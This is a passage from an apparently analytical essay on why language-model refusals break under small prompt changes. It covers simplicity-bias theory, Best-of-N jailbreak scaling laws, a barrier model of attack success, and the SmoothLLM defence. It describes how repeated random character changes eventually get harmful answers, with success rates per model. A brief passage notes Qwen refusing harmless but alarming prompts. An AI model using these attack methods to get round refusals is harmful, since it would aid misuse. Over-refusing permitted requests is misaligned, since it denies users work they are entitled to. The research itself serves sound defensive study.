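Research on this subject mostly measures simplicity by total influence, which it calls "average sensitivity". In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. Both learned functions of low sensitivity first, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions. When some training labels were wrong, transformers still learned functions that depend on only a few inputs almost perfectly, whereas LSTMs fitted the errors. Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) connected average sensitivity to "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

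Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proposed a mechanism. Attention layers take weighted averages over the positions in a text. If the weights are fairly even, changing one of $n$ inputs moves the average by only about $1/n$. To compute a parity, the network has to turn this tiny movement into the opposite output. It can do so with layer normalisation, which multiplies a list of activations by

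$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If both are close to zero, the multiplier is enormous.

Let $B(x)$ be the combined amplification over all layers on input $x$. Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[B(x)^2\right] \;\ge\; \frac{I[f]}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the network's weights and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. For parity, $I[f] = n$, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$, and longer inputs require larger weights or more amplification. For majority, $I[f]$ is only about $0.8\sqrt n$, and the right-hand side doesn't grow.

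Extreme amplification requires activations that are almost equal, and small random changes to the weights usually spoil this. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$. Hahn and Rofin measure how much it changes when the weights move a distance $r$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = r}\left[\left(T_{\theta + \Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\right)^2\right].$$

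For a network with outputs $\pm1$, this is at least about $I[f]/n$ on long enough inputs, however small $r$ is. For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 on every input. The correct weights therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which training by small steps is unlikely to find. For majority, the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows.

In one experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random functions of ten bits. The transformers' predictions for the remaining inputs made the completed functions less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on the completed functions also reached flatter minima than transformers trained on the originals.

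The theorem concerns very long inputs to encoders, which read text in both directions, while chat models read from left to right. It describes the error near a solution, not the path training takes. It also doesn't apply in the same way to a network that writes out intermediate steps. When a network computes a parity by updating a running result after each bit, each step has low sensitivity, and Hahn and Rofin found little increase in sharpness even at lengths of about 300. A model that reasons before it answers might therefore be able to learn a more complicated refusal rule, although they didn't test this.

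In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. They proved that, when inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs whose output stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. Only about 63% of Boolean functions have such an input, so how common these functions are doesn't fully explain the result. In their experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

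### Low sensitivity and few features

Although these results show a bias towards simple functions, they don't show a bias towards shortcuts. In a conjunction of order $k$, each feature matters only if the other $k-1$ are present, so its average sensitivity is $k/2^{k-1}$. This is never more than the average sensitivity of a rule with one feature:

| Rule | Degree | Average sensitivity | Inputs whose output no single flip changes |
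|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| AND of 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 50% |
| AND of 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Parity of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A preference for low average sensitivity would therefore favour the AND of ten features over the shortcut. The theorem by Kövér and colleagues also supports this, because for long enough inputs it rules out any rule that copies a single bit of the input but doesn't rule out conjunctions. Their transformers did learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, though, so we can infer little from the theorem about what is hard to learn in practice.

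The order changes if most features are usually present. When each of ten features is present 90% of the time, the AND has an average sensitivity of $10 \times 0.9^9$, or about 3.9, while the one-feature rule's stays at 1. So which rule is "simpler" depends on the mix of training prompts.

A preference for low-degree functions would favour the shortcut directly. Abbe and colleagues proposed such a bias in 2023 and proved it for two simplified kinds of network. According to Hahn and Rofin, the evidence for transformers was limited to experiments on three functions. Their own theorem penalises functions with a lot of weight on products of nearly all the inputs. In a prompt with hundreds of inputs, neither a one-feature rule nor a conjunction of ten features has any weight on such products, so the theorem doesn't favour one over the other.

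### Learning from noisy features

Errors in the training inputs can produce a preference for simpler rules even without any bias in the network. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) drew random strings of bits $x$ and computed the correct label $f(x)$ for each. They flipped each bit with probability $p$ to get a noisy string $z$, and trained networks to predict $f(x)$ from $z$. They tested whether the networks would learn $f$ itself and so give the right output on clean strings.

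The best prediction from $z$ is the more probable label, given all the clean strings that $z$ could have come from:

$$f^*(z) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_S (1-2p)^{|S|}\, \hat f(S)\, z^S\Big).$$

This is smoothing, applied to the target of training. Noise shrinks the coefficients on large products most, so $f^*$ is usually less sensitive than $f$. For random functions of many bits, a single flip changes $f$ half the time. Peters and colleagues show that it changes $f^*$ with average probability

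$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}\right),$$

which is about 34% at $p = 0.2$.

When the correct rule is a conjunction, the model should refuse only if all $k$ features are present. If the noisy string $z$ has all $k$ features, the clean string also had all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. Once this probability falls below one half, the model minimises its errors on the noisy data by never refusing. This happens at about 21% noise for three features and 6.7% for ten.

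For parities, and for majorities of an odd number of bits, $f^*$ and $f$ are the same. Peters and colleagues tested majorities of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50, with 300 training runs for each type of network and noise level. At modest noise levels, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM and came close to the highest possible accuracy. For a parity of four bits hidden among 20, many runs failed for both types of network, but only transformers ever learned the function from noisy inputs.

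These successes were exceptions. Peters and colleagues next generated 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to seven of its ten inputs. The transformers' accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible, but they usually failed to learn $f$. They succeeded mainly when $f$ and $f^*$ had similar sensitivity and similar accuracy on the noisy data.

This doesn't yet show that a preference for simplicity caused the failures, because any good learner will choose $f^*$ if it is much more accurate than $f$ on the training data. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function where the two are almost equally accurate. Their target outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, and the noise level is 20%. The formula then gives an $f^*$ that differs from the target only by also outputting 1 when exactly two bits are 1. This raises accuracy on noisy data by about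 0.4 percentage points and lowers average sensitivity from 3.5 to about 2.6.

The transformers moved towards $f^*$, whereas the LSTMs memorised their training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function $f$, but only if the term had the right strength. (The paper's abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula penalises low sensitivity.) The same method failed for the majority function on four bits at 32% noise, where $f^*$ gives the same output on most inputs and is much more accurate than $f$ on noisy data.

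### What carries over to refusal

In refusal training, a flipped bit would correspond to a concept that the model misreads, such as a reference to a weapon that it doesn't recognise. If developers label the prompt by its real meaning, the training data pairs a correct label with a wrong feature. The rule that best fits such data is a smoothed version of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and it could leave out rare combinations of concepts that matter. An attacker could then search for prompts on which the smoothed rule differs from the true boundary.

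Applying the results to refusal in this way is conjecture. Peters and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on uniformly random bits with independent errors, while refusal training starts with a model that already represents many concepts. The effect also needs a fair amount of noise, since $f$ and $f^*$ mostly coincided below about 10% noise for their random functions. These experiments can't show how often a large model misreads a concept.

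A shortcut could also be in the readout rather than in recognition, with the model learning too crude a rule for when to turn detected harm into a refusal. This would fit the rewordings that got Llama-3.1-8B to answer while hardly affecting its harm features.

### Rewarding stability during training

If fragile refusals come from a rule that is too sensitive, training could reward stability directly. Haris and colleagues tested such a reward. For each training input $X$ they make a copy $Y$ in which random tokens replace some of the originals, and add the following term to the quantity that training minimises:

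$$-\gamma \sum_i M(X)_i\, M(Y)_i .$$

Here $M(X)_i$ is the probability the model assigns to output $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward. The sum is largest when the model confidently gives the same output for both inputs.

On addition modulo 113, the reward cut the training needed from about 4,500 steps to about 3,300. Haris and colleagues report a similar speed-up for parities of two or three bits with noisy labels. With the reward, a model they trained to predict the next token in Wikipedia text reached 70% accuracy within 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. That model was tiny, with four layers, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples. None of the tests involved refusal.

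A model can earn all of this reward for stability by always giving the same output, which makes the reward a weak way to protect refusals. If most training prompts are harmless, the model could answer everything, and only the rest of the training objective would prevent it. A long conjunction, which refuses only when many conditions all hold, is so stable on average that it already earns almost the full reward, however fragile its refusals are. To protect refusals, developers would have to apply the reward specifically to harmful prompts.

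Consistency training teaches a model to treat a request the same way when the prompt changes but the request's meaning doesn't. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired direct requests with versions that add a jailbreak. One method trains the model to give the altered request the same response it gave the direct one. The other trains it to have similar internal activity on both prompts, at the tokens their endings share. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues, and matching responses worked better against jailbreaks.

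*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) likewise treats jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance" and trains on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbroken versions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds methods that match attention weights or activity in the feed-forward layers.

Pairs like these could correct the shortcut in the mystery novel example. If developers add a rewording without "murderer" for each of the 490 standard harmful prompts, the one-word rule is right on only 980 of 1,490 prompts, or 66%, so it no longer fits the data. But consistency training uses the model's own responses as targets, so if the model wrongly answers the direct request, it learns to answer the rewording too.

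### Stability to changes in the weights

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, studied a different kind of stability. They left the prompts alone and added noise to a model's weights or internal activations, or stored its numbers with less precision. After ordinary safety training, they applied a few steps of zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates how to improve the weights by trying small random changes to them:

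$$g = \frac{L(\theta + \beta v) - L(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v .$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $v$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is the size of the step. On average, following $-g$ lowers the loss over a neighbourhood of $\theta$ and not just at $\theta$, which should lead to flatter minima.

The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as judged by the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

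| Change to the model | Original | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Activation noise at 10% of normal variation | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Ordinary safety training accounted for most of the improvement. The extra steps helped a little more and took only about 150 seconds, after 19 minutes of ordinary training.

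Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives a reason to expect flatness to provide some robustness to prompt changes too, since a network in a very flat minimum can't compute a function as sensitive as parity. But a conjunction has low average sensitivity, so a network that computes one to decide when to refuse could be in a flat minimum and still stop refusing when a prompt changes slightly. Measuring flatness in the weights therefore can't replace testing with altered prompts.

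### The cost of too much stability

Some small changes to a prompt should change the output. Two questions asking who the murderer is in different novels may differ by a single word, so a model whose output no single word can change must get at least one of them wrong. Random token replacement sometimes makes this kind of change, and rewarding stability then encourages the wrong output.

As the calculation for conjunctions showed, smoothing can make a rule miss a rare harm that depends on many features. It can also make the rule miss a harmless exception, because exceptions are conjunctions too. For example, "kill" normally suggests violence, except when the prompt concerns a computer and the target is a running program. If the rule is too smooth, it drops this exception and the model refuses. Qwen's refusals of harmless but alarming prompts look like this kind of error, although Qwen was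 not trained for stability in these experiments.

Consistency training has a similar risk if every pair starts from a harmful request. If all the altered versions use role-play, for example, a model could fit the data by refusing role-play in general, so developers also need harmless requests with the same framing. Irpan and colleagues allowed for this by choosing training settings for their jailbreak experiments with a score that combined resistance to jailbreaks and the rate of answering benign requests.

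Their experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, give some evidence about the side effects of this training. Training models to ignore the user's suggested answer didn't reduce their accuracy on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For two models with 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about two standard errors. But the correct answers to these questions never depended on the cue that the models learned to ignore. When a model decides whether to refuse, the stated purpose of a request can be a false excuse in one prompt and a good reason to answer in another.

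Liu and colleagues measured the side effects of their method by how well the model predicted ordinary text and by its accuracy on 11 general tasks. The zeroth-order steps hardly changed either. These tests would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless questions about killing a computer process. Detecting this requires testing the model on harmless prompts close to the refusal boundary, before and after the training.

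## Breaking refusal by repeated random changes

Best-of-N sampling is the known jailbreak closest to the noise in the theory. An attacker makes random changes to a refused request, sends it, and tries again with new ones until the model answers. The attack relies only on the number of tries, so even a low conditional flip rate can be enough for it to succeed.

### Results on models from 2024

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the method and tested it on 159 harmful requests. They randomly shuffled letters within words, switched capitals and altered a few characters, but kept the text readable to people. Within 10,000 tries, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. When each request was sent once without changes, Sonnet answered 0.6% and Gemini Pro none. Sonnet answered 41% within 100 tries.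 The researchers checked by hand every response that their automatic judge had flagged, but they counted partial answers as successes.

A variant that had worked once often failed when resent. Over 100 repeats at temperature 1, successful variants produced a harmful answer 46% of the time from Sonnet, 24% from GPT-4o and about 15% from the two Gemini models. When asked to describe successful and unsuccessful variants, the models identified no difference between them. Differences in how many tries each request took were more consistent across models, with a rank correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs.

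### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable run against a frontier model from 2026. The closest figures are in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which applied six fixed text transformations, such as encodings and ciphers, to 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models classified the response as harmful. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). An attack that adapted its prompts to the models' replies worked on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

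The transformations were fixed, so these rates don't show what thousands of fresh random variants would achieve. Timm and colleagues came closer to Best-of-N in this respect when they tried random combinations of jailbreak techniques on 2026 models. Against Grok and Gemini, the subject areas' order of vulnerability was almost the same for random combinations as for expert-built ones (a correlation of 0.93), so undirected search found much the same weak points as the experts did, but less efficiently.

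### From one try to ten thousand

If each random change independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a refusal, the chance that at least one of 10,000 changes breaks it is $1 - 0.999^{10000}$, or 99.995%. A refusal that survives 999 out of 1,000 random changes is very stable by the standards of noise sensitivity, but it gives almost no protection against someone who can try 10,000 times.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same success rate. An average of 0.1% can also arise in other ways:

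| Tries per request | Every request at 0.1% | 10% of requests at 0.91%, the rest at 0.01% | 0.1% of requests always answered, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 67% | 0.1% |

For a given average success rate per try, the share of requests broken grows fastest when all requests are equally vulnerable. Otherwise the easy requests break early and later tries go to harder ones. Franco had 17 successes against Fable 5. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 10,000 tries per request would break about 97% of requests. If instead only one transformation worked on each of the requests that broke, and no transformation worked on the others, more tries would never break more than 0.2%.

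Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured both the rate per try and the result of 100 tries, using random character changes on three older open models without added defences. The last column shows what 100 tries would achieve if all requests had the average rate:

| Model | Success per try | Requests broken in 100 tries | Expected with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 89% | over 99.9% |
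| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 62% | 98.7% |

Gemma refused 38% of the requests on all 100 tries, about 30 times the share we would expect if every request had the same chance of breaking on each try. Its average break rate per try therefore describes most of its refusals poorly.

### A power law from varied success rates

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted their data:

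$$-\ln(\text{ASR}_N) \approx a N^{-b}.$$

When the success rate is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so that share falls as a power of $N$. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 10,000 tries on text requests with an average error of 4.4%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where such a law could come from. Let $\theta$ be the success rate per try for one request. All $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, so the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ tries is the average of this quantity over all requests. For large $N$, nearly all the unbroken requests have a $\theta$ of around $1/N$ or less. Feng and colleagues assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves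 between 0 and 1. The share of requests with a success rate below a small value $t$ is then proportional to $t^a$ for some constant $a$, which makes the unbroken share proportional to $N^{-a}$. If $a = 0.5$, ten times as many tries reduce the unbroken share by a factor of about 3.2.

They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points across several attacks, models and judges. A naive method, which treats any request with no success in 100 tries as unbreakable, was off by 12 points. For random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true success rate under one judge was 92.6%. Their method predicted 89.4%, and the naive method predicted 77.2%.

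The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse than a trained suffix generator on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. One explanation is that an attack with a higher average success rate per try can also have more requests on which it almost never succeeds, so extra tries help it less.

### The barrier model

Feng and colleagues describe how success rates vary between requests, without saying why a particular variant succeeds. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows a model from physics, in which a particle needs enough heat to cross a barrier. A variant of a request gets an unsafe response with probability

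$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T},$$

capped at 1, where $T$ is the temperature used for sampling. The barrier $\alpha$ is the same for every variant of a request. The additional barrier $\eta$ is drawn afresh for each variant from an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$, so its average is $1/\beta$. A large $\beta$ means that most variants face only a small additional barrier. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between requests, and five numbers describe how:

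- the mean of $\alpha$, which measures how safe the model is on a typical request even when the variant is as favourable as possible;
- the spread of $\alpha$ across requests;
- the mean of $\ln\beta$, which measures how susceptible the model is to this kind of random change;
- the spread of $\ln\beta$ across requests;
- the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\ln\beta$.

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding Gaussian noise directly to the embeddings of the user's words, which requires access to the model. The same form of statistical model also fitted a control experiment with character changes, but with different parameter values. For two Qwen models, Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of 100 variants of each of 400 harmful requests, or 12 million responses per model. For the other three models, Biroli used 100 requests, with 40 variants of each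 and 20 to 32 responses per variant. In a separate run, each Qwen model answered 10,000 variants of every request, once per variant.

The temperature tests are the best evidence that $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are distinct. In the formula, only $\eta$ is divided by $T$, and the values fitted at five temperatures matched this. With $\alpha$ fitted at $T = 1$, the formula predicted success at the other four temperatures with at most about a quarter of the error from dividing the whole barrier by $T$. This supports the formula but doesn't show that text generation literally resembles a particle crossing a barrier.

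### Randomness in the prompt and in the answer

When Hughes and colleagues resampled successful variants at temperature 1, a variant that had worked once did not work every time, so refusal was not a fixed yes-or-no (Boolean) function of the prompt. At temperature 0, successful variants tended either to keep working or to keep failing, which is closer to how a Boolean function behaves.

The barrier model keeps the two kinds of randomness apart. Averaged over variants, the success rate is

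$$q = e^{-\alpha}\,\frac{\beta T}{1 + \beta T}.$$

The first factor is the highest rate any variant can reach, and the second is the fraction of it that an average variant achieves. We can also work out how often a variant that has worked once should work again. Variants with higher rates are more likely to be the ones that succeed, so the answer is the average of $p^2$ divided by the average of $p$, which equals $e^{-\alpha}(1+\beta T)/(2+\beta T)$. For a typical request at $T = 1$, Biroli's fitted values imply roughly the following:

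| Model | Best possible variant | Average variant | Variant that has worked once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63% | 8% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning | 57% | 50% | 51% |

In Llama, success depends heavily on which variant the attacker draws. In Gemma, variants of the same request hardly differ in how often they succeed, so success depends mostly on chance in sampling the answer. A refusal function with one output per prompt could describe Llama's failures reasonably well, but it would leave out the sampling randomness that accounts for most of the variation in Gemma.

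Randomness in the model's answers can be enough to break refusal, as when Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests to Llama 2, but randomly changing the prompt usually raises the success rate a lot. With 500 tries at temperature 1, random changes broke refusal on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the prompt unchanged, in the three models for which Hughes and colleagues give figures. Running Best-of-N at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in the answers, lowered its success rate by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

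Repeating an attack is useless if nothing differs between tries. Zhang and colleagues found that their 100 tries of a fixed prompt at temperature 0 had in effect been a single attempt, so they raised the temperature to 1 and ran everything again.

A safety system can also add randomness. In one defence, the model assesses the request and answers it in the same response, so each try produces a new safety decision as well as a new answer. In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B, this defence stopped 99.8% of individual tries, but at least one try succeeded within 100 tries for 12 of 100 requests. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of tries, but the attacker succeeded on just 10 requests, so the classifier's failures must have been concentrated on fewer requests.

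### The case against a clean power law

In the barrier model, the logarithm of a request's average success rate is approximately normally distributed. Very low rates are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, because the probability density eventually falls faster than any power of the rate as the rate approaches zero. The number of requests that still have not succeeded should therefore fall with a growing exponent as the number of tries increases, whereas a power law has a constant exponent.

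For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli measured a local exponent of 0.33 at 30 tries, 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. At those rates, a tenfold increase in tries would cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 2 at the start of this range and nearly 8 at the end. With a stricter judge, the exponents were lower but still rose steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65.

Biroli then fitted the barrier model and Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution to at most 100 variants per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variants. The barrier model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for both Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. Extra parameters alone don't explain this advantage, because with one response per variant the barrier model's curve depends almost entirely on two quantities, the mean and spread of the log success rate, and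 the Beta distribution also has two parameters.

Still, Feng and colleagues claimed accuracy only up to 1,000 tries, and they tested real text changes on a commercial model. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, so either works for forecasts of that length. Their forecasts differ for the hardest requests, which matter most when defending against an attacker who keeps trying.

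Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a different departure from the power law. They sampled many answers to each prompt, with and without strings that automated search had chosen to weaken refusal. Let $P$ be the probability that a random request gets a safe answer on one try, and let $e^{-\mu}$ be the highest value that $P$ can approach. If enough requests lie near that limit, the unbroken share after $k$ tries is approximately

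$$C\,k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}.$$

When some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu = 0$ and only the power law remains. A strong attack can leave every request with a minimum chance of an unsafe answer, which makes $\mu$ positive and the decline exponential. If that minimum is 1%, fewer than 1 in 20,000 requests go 1,000 tries without an unsafe answer. Halder and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B under attack clearly departed from the power law, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to it.

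The decline in Biroli's data also becomes exponential eventually, but he attributes this to the size of the test set. With 400 requests, nearly all the remaining chance of refusal eventually comes from the single hardest one, and the survival probability of one request always falls exponentially. When he used smaller subsets of the requests, the exponential decline began earlier, as expected if this explanation is right.

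This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli tested only random noise, while they found their effect with strings chosen by search. Their comparison with unattacked prompts doesn't settle the question either, because an attack that raises every success rate also reduces a finite test set to its hardest request sooner. Repeating their experiment with increasingly large sets of requests would help separate the two explanations.

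### Errors by the judge

A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses will almost certainly report a success within 10,000 tries, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. This error rate also sets a minimum apparent success rate per try for every request, which alone could produce the exponential decline.

Biroli checked 500 responses from the smaller Qwen model by hand. After weighting for how common each type of response was, only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 responses that only the main judge had flagged were harmful, so the apparent successes on those requests are almost all judging errors. These errors affect the percentages in the table above, but not the general form of the barrier model, which also predicted well under the stricter judge.

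The judge that scores an attack can also be random. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack prompt as successful only if ten evaluations in a row came out harmful. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it had come from randomness in the judge's verdicts.

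### What the results reveal about order

How success grows with the number of tries depends only on how success rates are distributed across requests, so we can't use it to infer the order of a conjunction. A conjunction of ten features that each disappear 0.5% of the time breaks on about 5% of tries, and so does a rule with a single feature that disappears 5% of the time. Both produce the same curve however many tries the attacker makes, so the dispute over power laws has no bearing on premise 1.

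Biroli chose the noise level for each instruction-tuned model so that the median success rate fell between 1% and 5%, so these rates don't measure fragility either. Comparing the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B is more informative because both were tested with the same noise. The typical success rate was about 50% before instruction tuning and 1.3% after.

The slope test, which compares break rates at several low noise levels, could in principle reveal how many features have to fail together. Biroli published a suitable-looking series for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with six noise strengths. The last column is a calculation for comparison. It shows how often the same noise would cross a single flat boundary, placed at the distance that matches the 0.5% in the second row:

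| Noise strength | Median success rate | One flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 0.030 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.038 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.048 | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.060 | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.076 | 3.9% | 15% |

Between the first two rows, the noise grows by a quarter and the success rate increases fivefold, a slope of about 7 on a log-log graph. The next step is equally steep. The noise strength here is the size of a Gaussian disturbance, and the probability of losing a feature rises very steeply with that size. A single flat boundary therefore gives much the same numbers in the first four rows. So the slope does not show that about seven features have to fail together, as it would for bit flips, and it does not rule out a plain conjunction. Above 0.048, the noise destroys so much of the prompt that responses start to lose coherence, and the comparison with a flat boundary is no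 longer valid.

Llama-3.1-8B's refusals failed even more abruptly. The attack's median success rate was zero at a noise strength of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. If refusal depended on one flat boundary, a success rate of 18% at the higher strength would imply 12% at the lower one. The data fit better if refusal requires all of 1,000 features to stay within their own equally distant boundaries, which would imply 0.2% at the lower strength. That rule has no redundancy, but a highly redundant rule that tolerates damage up to a certain total and then fails would also fit the jump.

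These figures are also medians over many requests, and they rely on the judge that was usually wrong. The slope test, however, needs accurate break rates for individual prompts. Character changes would suit it better than embedding noise, because an experimenter can set the probability of each change directly, but Biroli tested them at only one strength. The experimenter would also need to know how often a given rate of character changes hides a concept from the model.

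## When random noise restores refusal and when it does not

Adding random noise to a jailbroken prompt can restore refusal for one large class of attacks, which append a meaningless string of characters, chosen by automated search, to a harmful request. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters in the string usually makes the model refuse again. This suggests that these attacks don't act like random noise on refusal, since adding more noise shouldn't help if they did.

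### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this finding into a defence with five steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming prompt, typically ten.
2. Randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know where an attack string might be.
3. Have the model respond to every copy.
4. Judge each response as harmful or not, and take the majority verdict.
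5. Return one of the responses that agree with the majority.

Without a defence, the attack strings succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an early open model, and on 51% of requests to Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters in the strings cut the success rate to below 1%. The paper's text gives this figure for inserted characters and for runs of adjacent changes, but a caption gives it for scattered replacements. The full defence also cut the success rate to below 1% on both models when it used scattered replacements and more than six copies.

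The noise also damages ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 64.3% with 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters replaced at scattered positions. Replacing runs of adjacent characters lowered it only to 70.3%.

### The attack string as a conjunction

These results make sense if the attack, rather than the refusal, is the fragile conjunction. This is the negated rule from earlier, in which the model answers only if all the attack features are present.

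Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how quickly such attacks on Llama 2 fail. For $i$ scattered replacements in the string, they fitted the curve

$$\text{ASR}(i) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013 .$$

An attack that needs every one of a set of characters to stay intact would produce an exponential decline like this. If it needs $c$ particular characters out of 100, a random replacement misses all of them with probability $1 - c/100$, so the attack survives $i$ replacements with probability about $(1 - c/100)^i$. The fitted rate corresponds to $c \approx 31$.

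For runs of adjacent characters, the fitted rate is 0.112, less than a third of the rate for scattered changes. That would make sense if the attack depends on whole tokens of three or four characters, because adjacent changes hit fewer tokens. This inference is rough because the paper labels its curves inconsistently and each curve pools many strings, some of which may contain redundancy.

### What averaging does to the Fourier expansion

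Let $a(x)$ be 1 if the model answers prompt $x$ and 0 if it refuses. Averaging over noisy copies $y$ of $x$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a(y)\right] = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\, \hat a(S)\, x^S .$$

As with noise stability, averaging shrinks products of many features the most. It therefore hardly changes a rule that depends mostly on single features but nearly erases one that depends on products of many features.

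If the model answers only when $k$ attack features are all present, its expansion has $2^k$ coefficients of size $2^{-k}$. On the attack prompt they add up to 1. After averaging they add up to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, 2^{-k} \rho^j = \left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right)^k = (1-\delta)^k .$$

With 31 features and 10% noise, about 4% of copies keep every feature intact, so the model refuses most copies. With only five features, 59% of copies keep them all, and the model still answers most copies.

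The same calculation applies to refusal. If a model refused only when 31 characters of the harmful request were all intact, 10% noise would remove 96% of its refusals, and SmoothLLM would make it answer plain harmful requests. Since the defence works, refusal in these models must survive character noise much better than the attack strings do. The judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, so the low success rates mean that refusal phrases did return, although an apology for not understanding garbled text would also count as a refusal. Best-of-N can still succeed because it needs only one failed refusal in thousands of tries, whereas SmoothLLM's vote fails only if refusal fails on most copies.

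This is evidence against premise 1, though weaker if the features are concepts rather than characters, because a few typing errors rarely hide a concept.

### The certified radius

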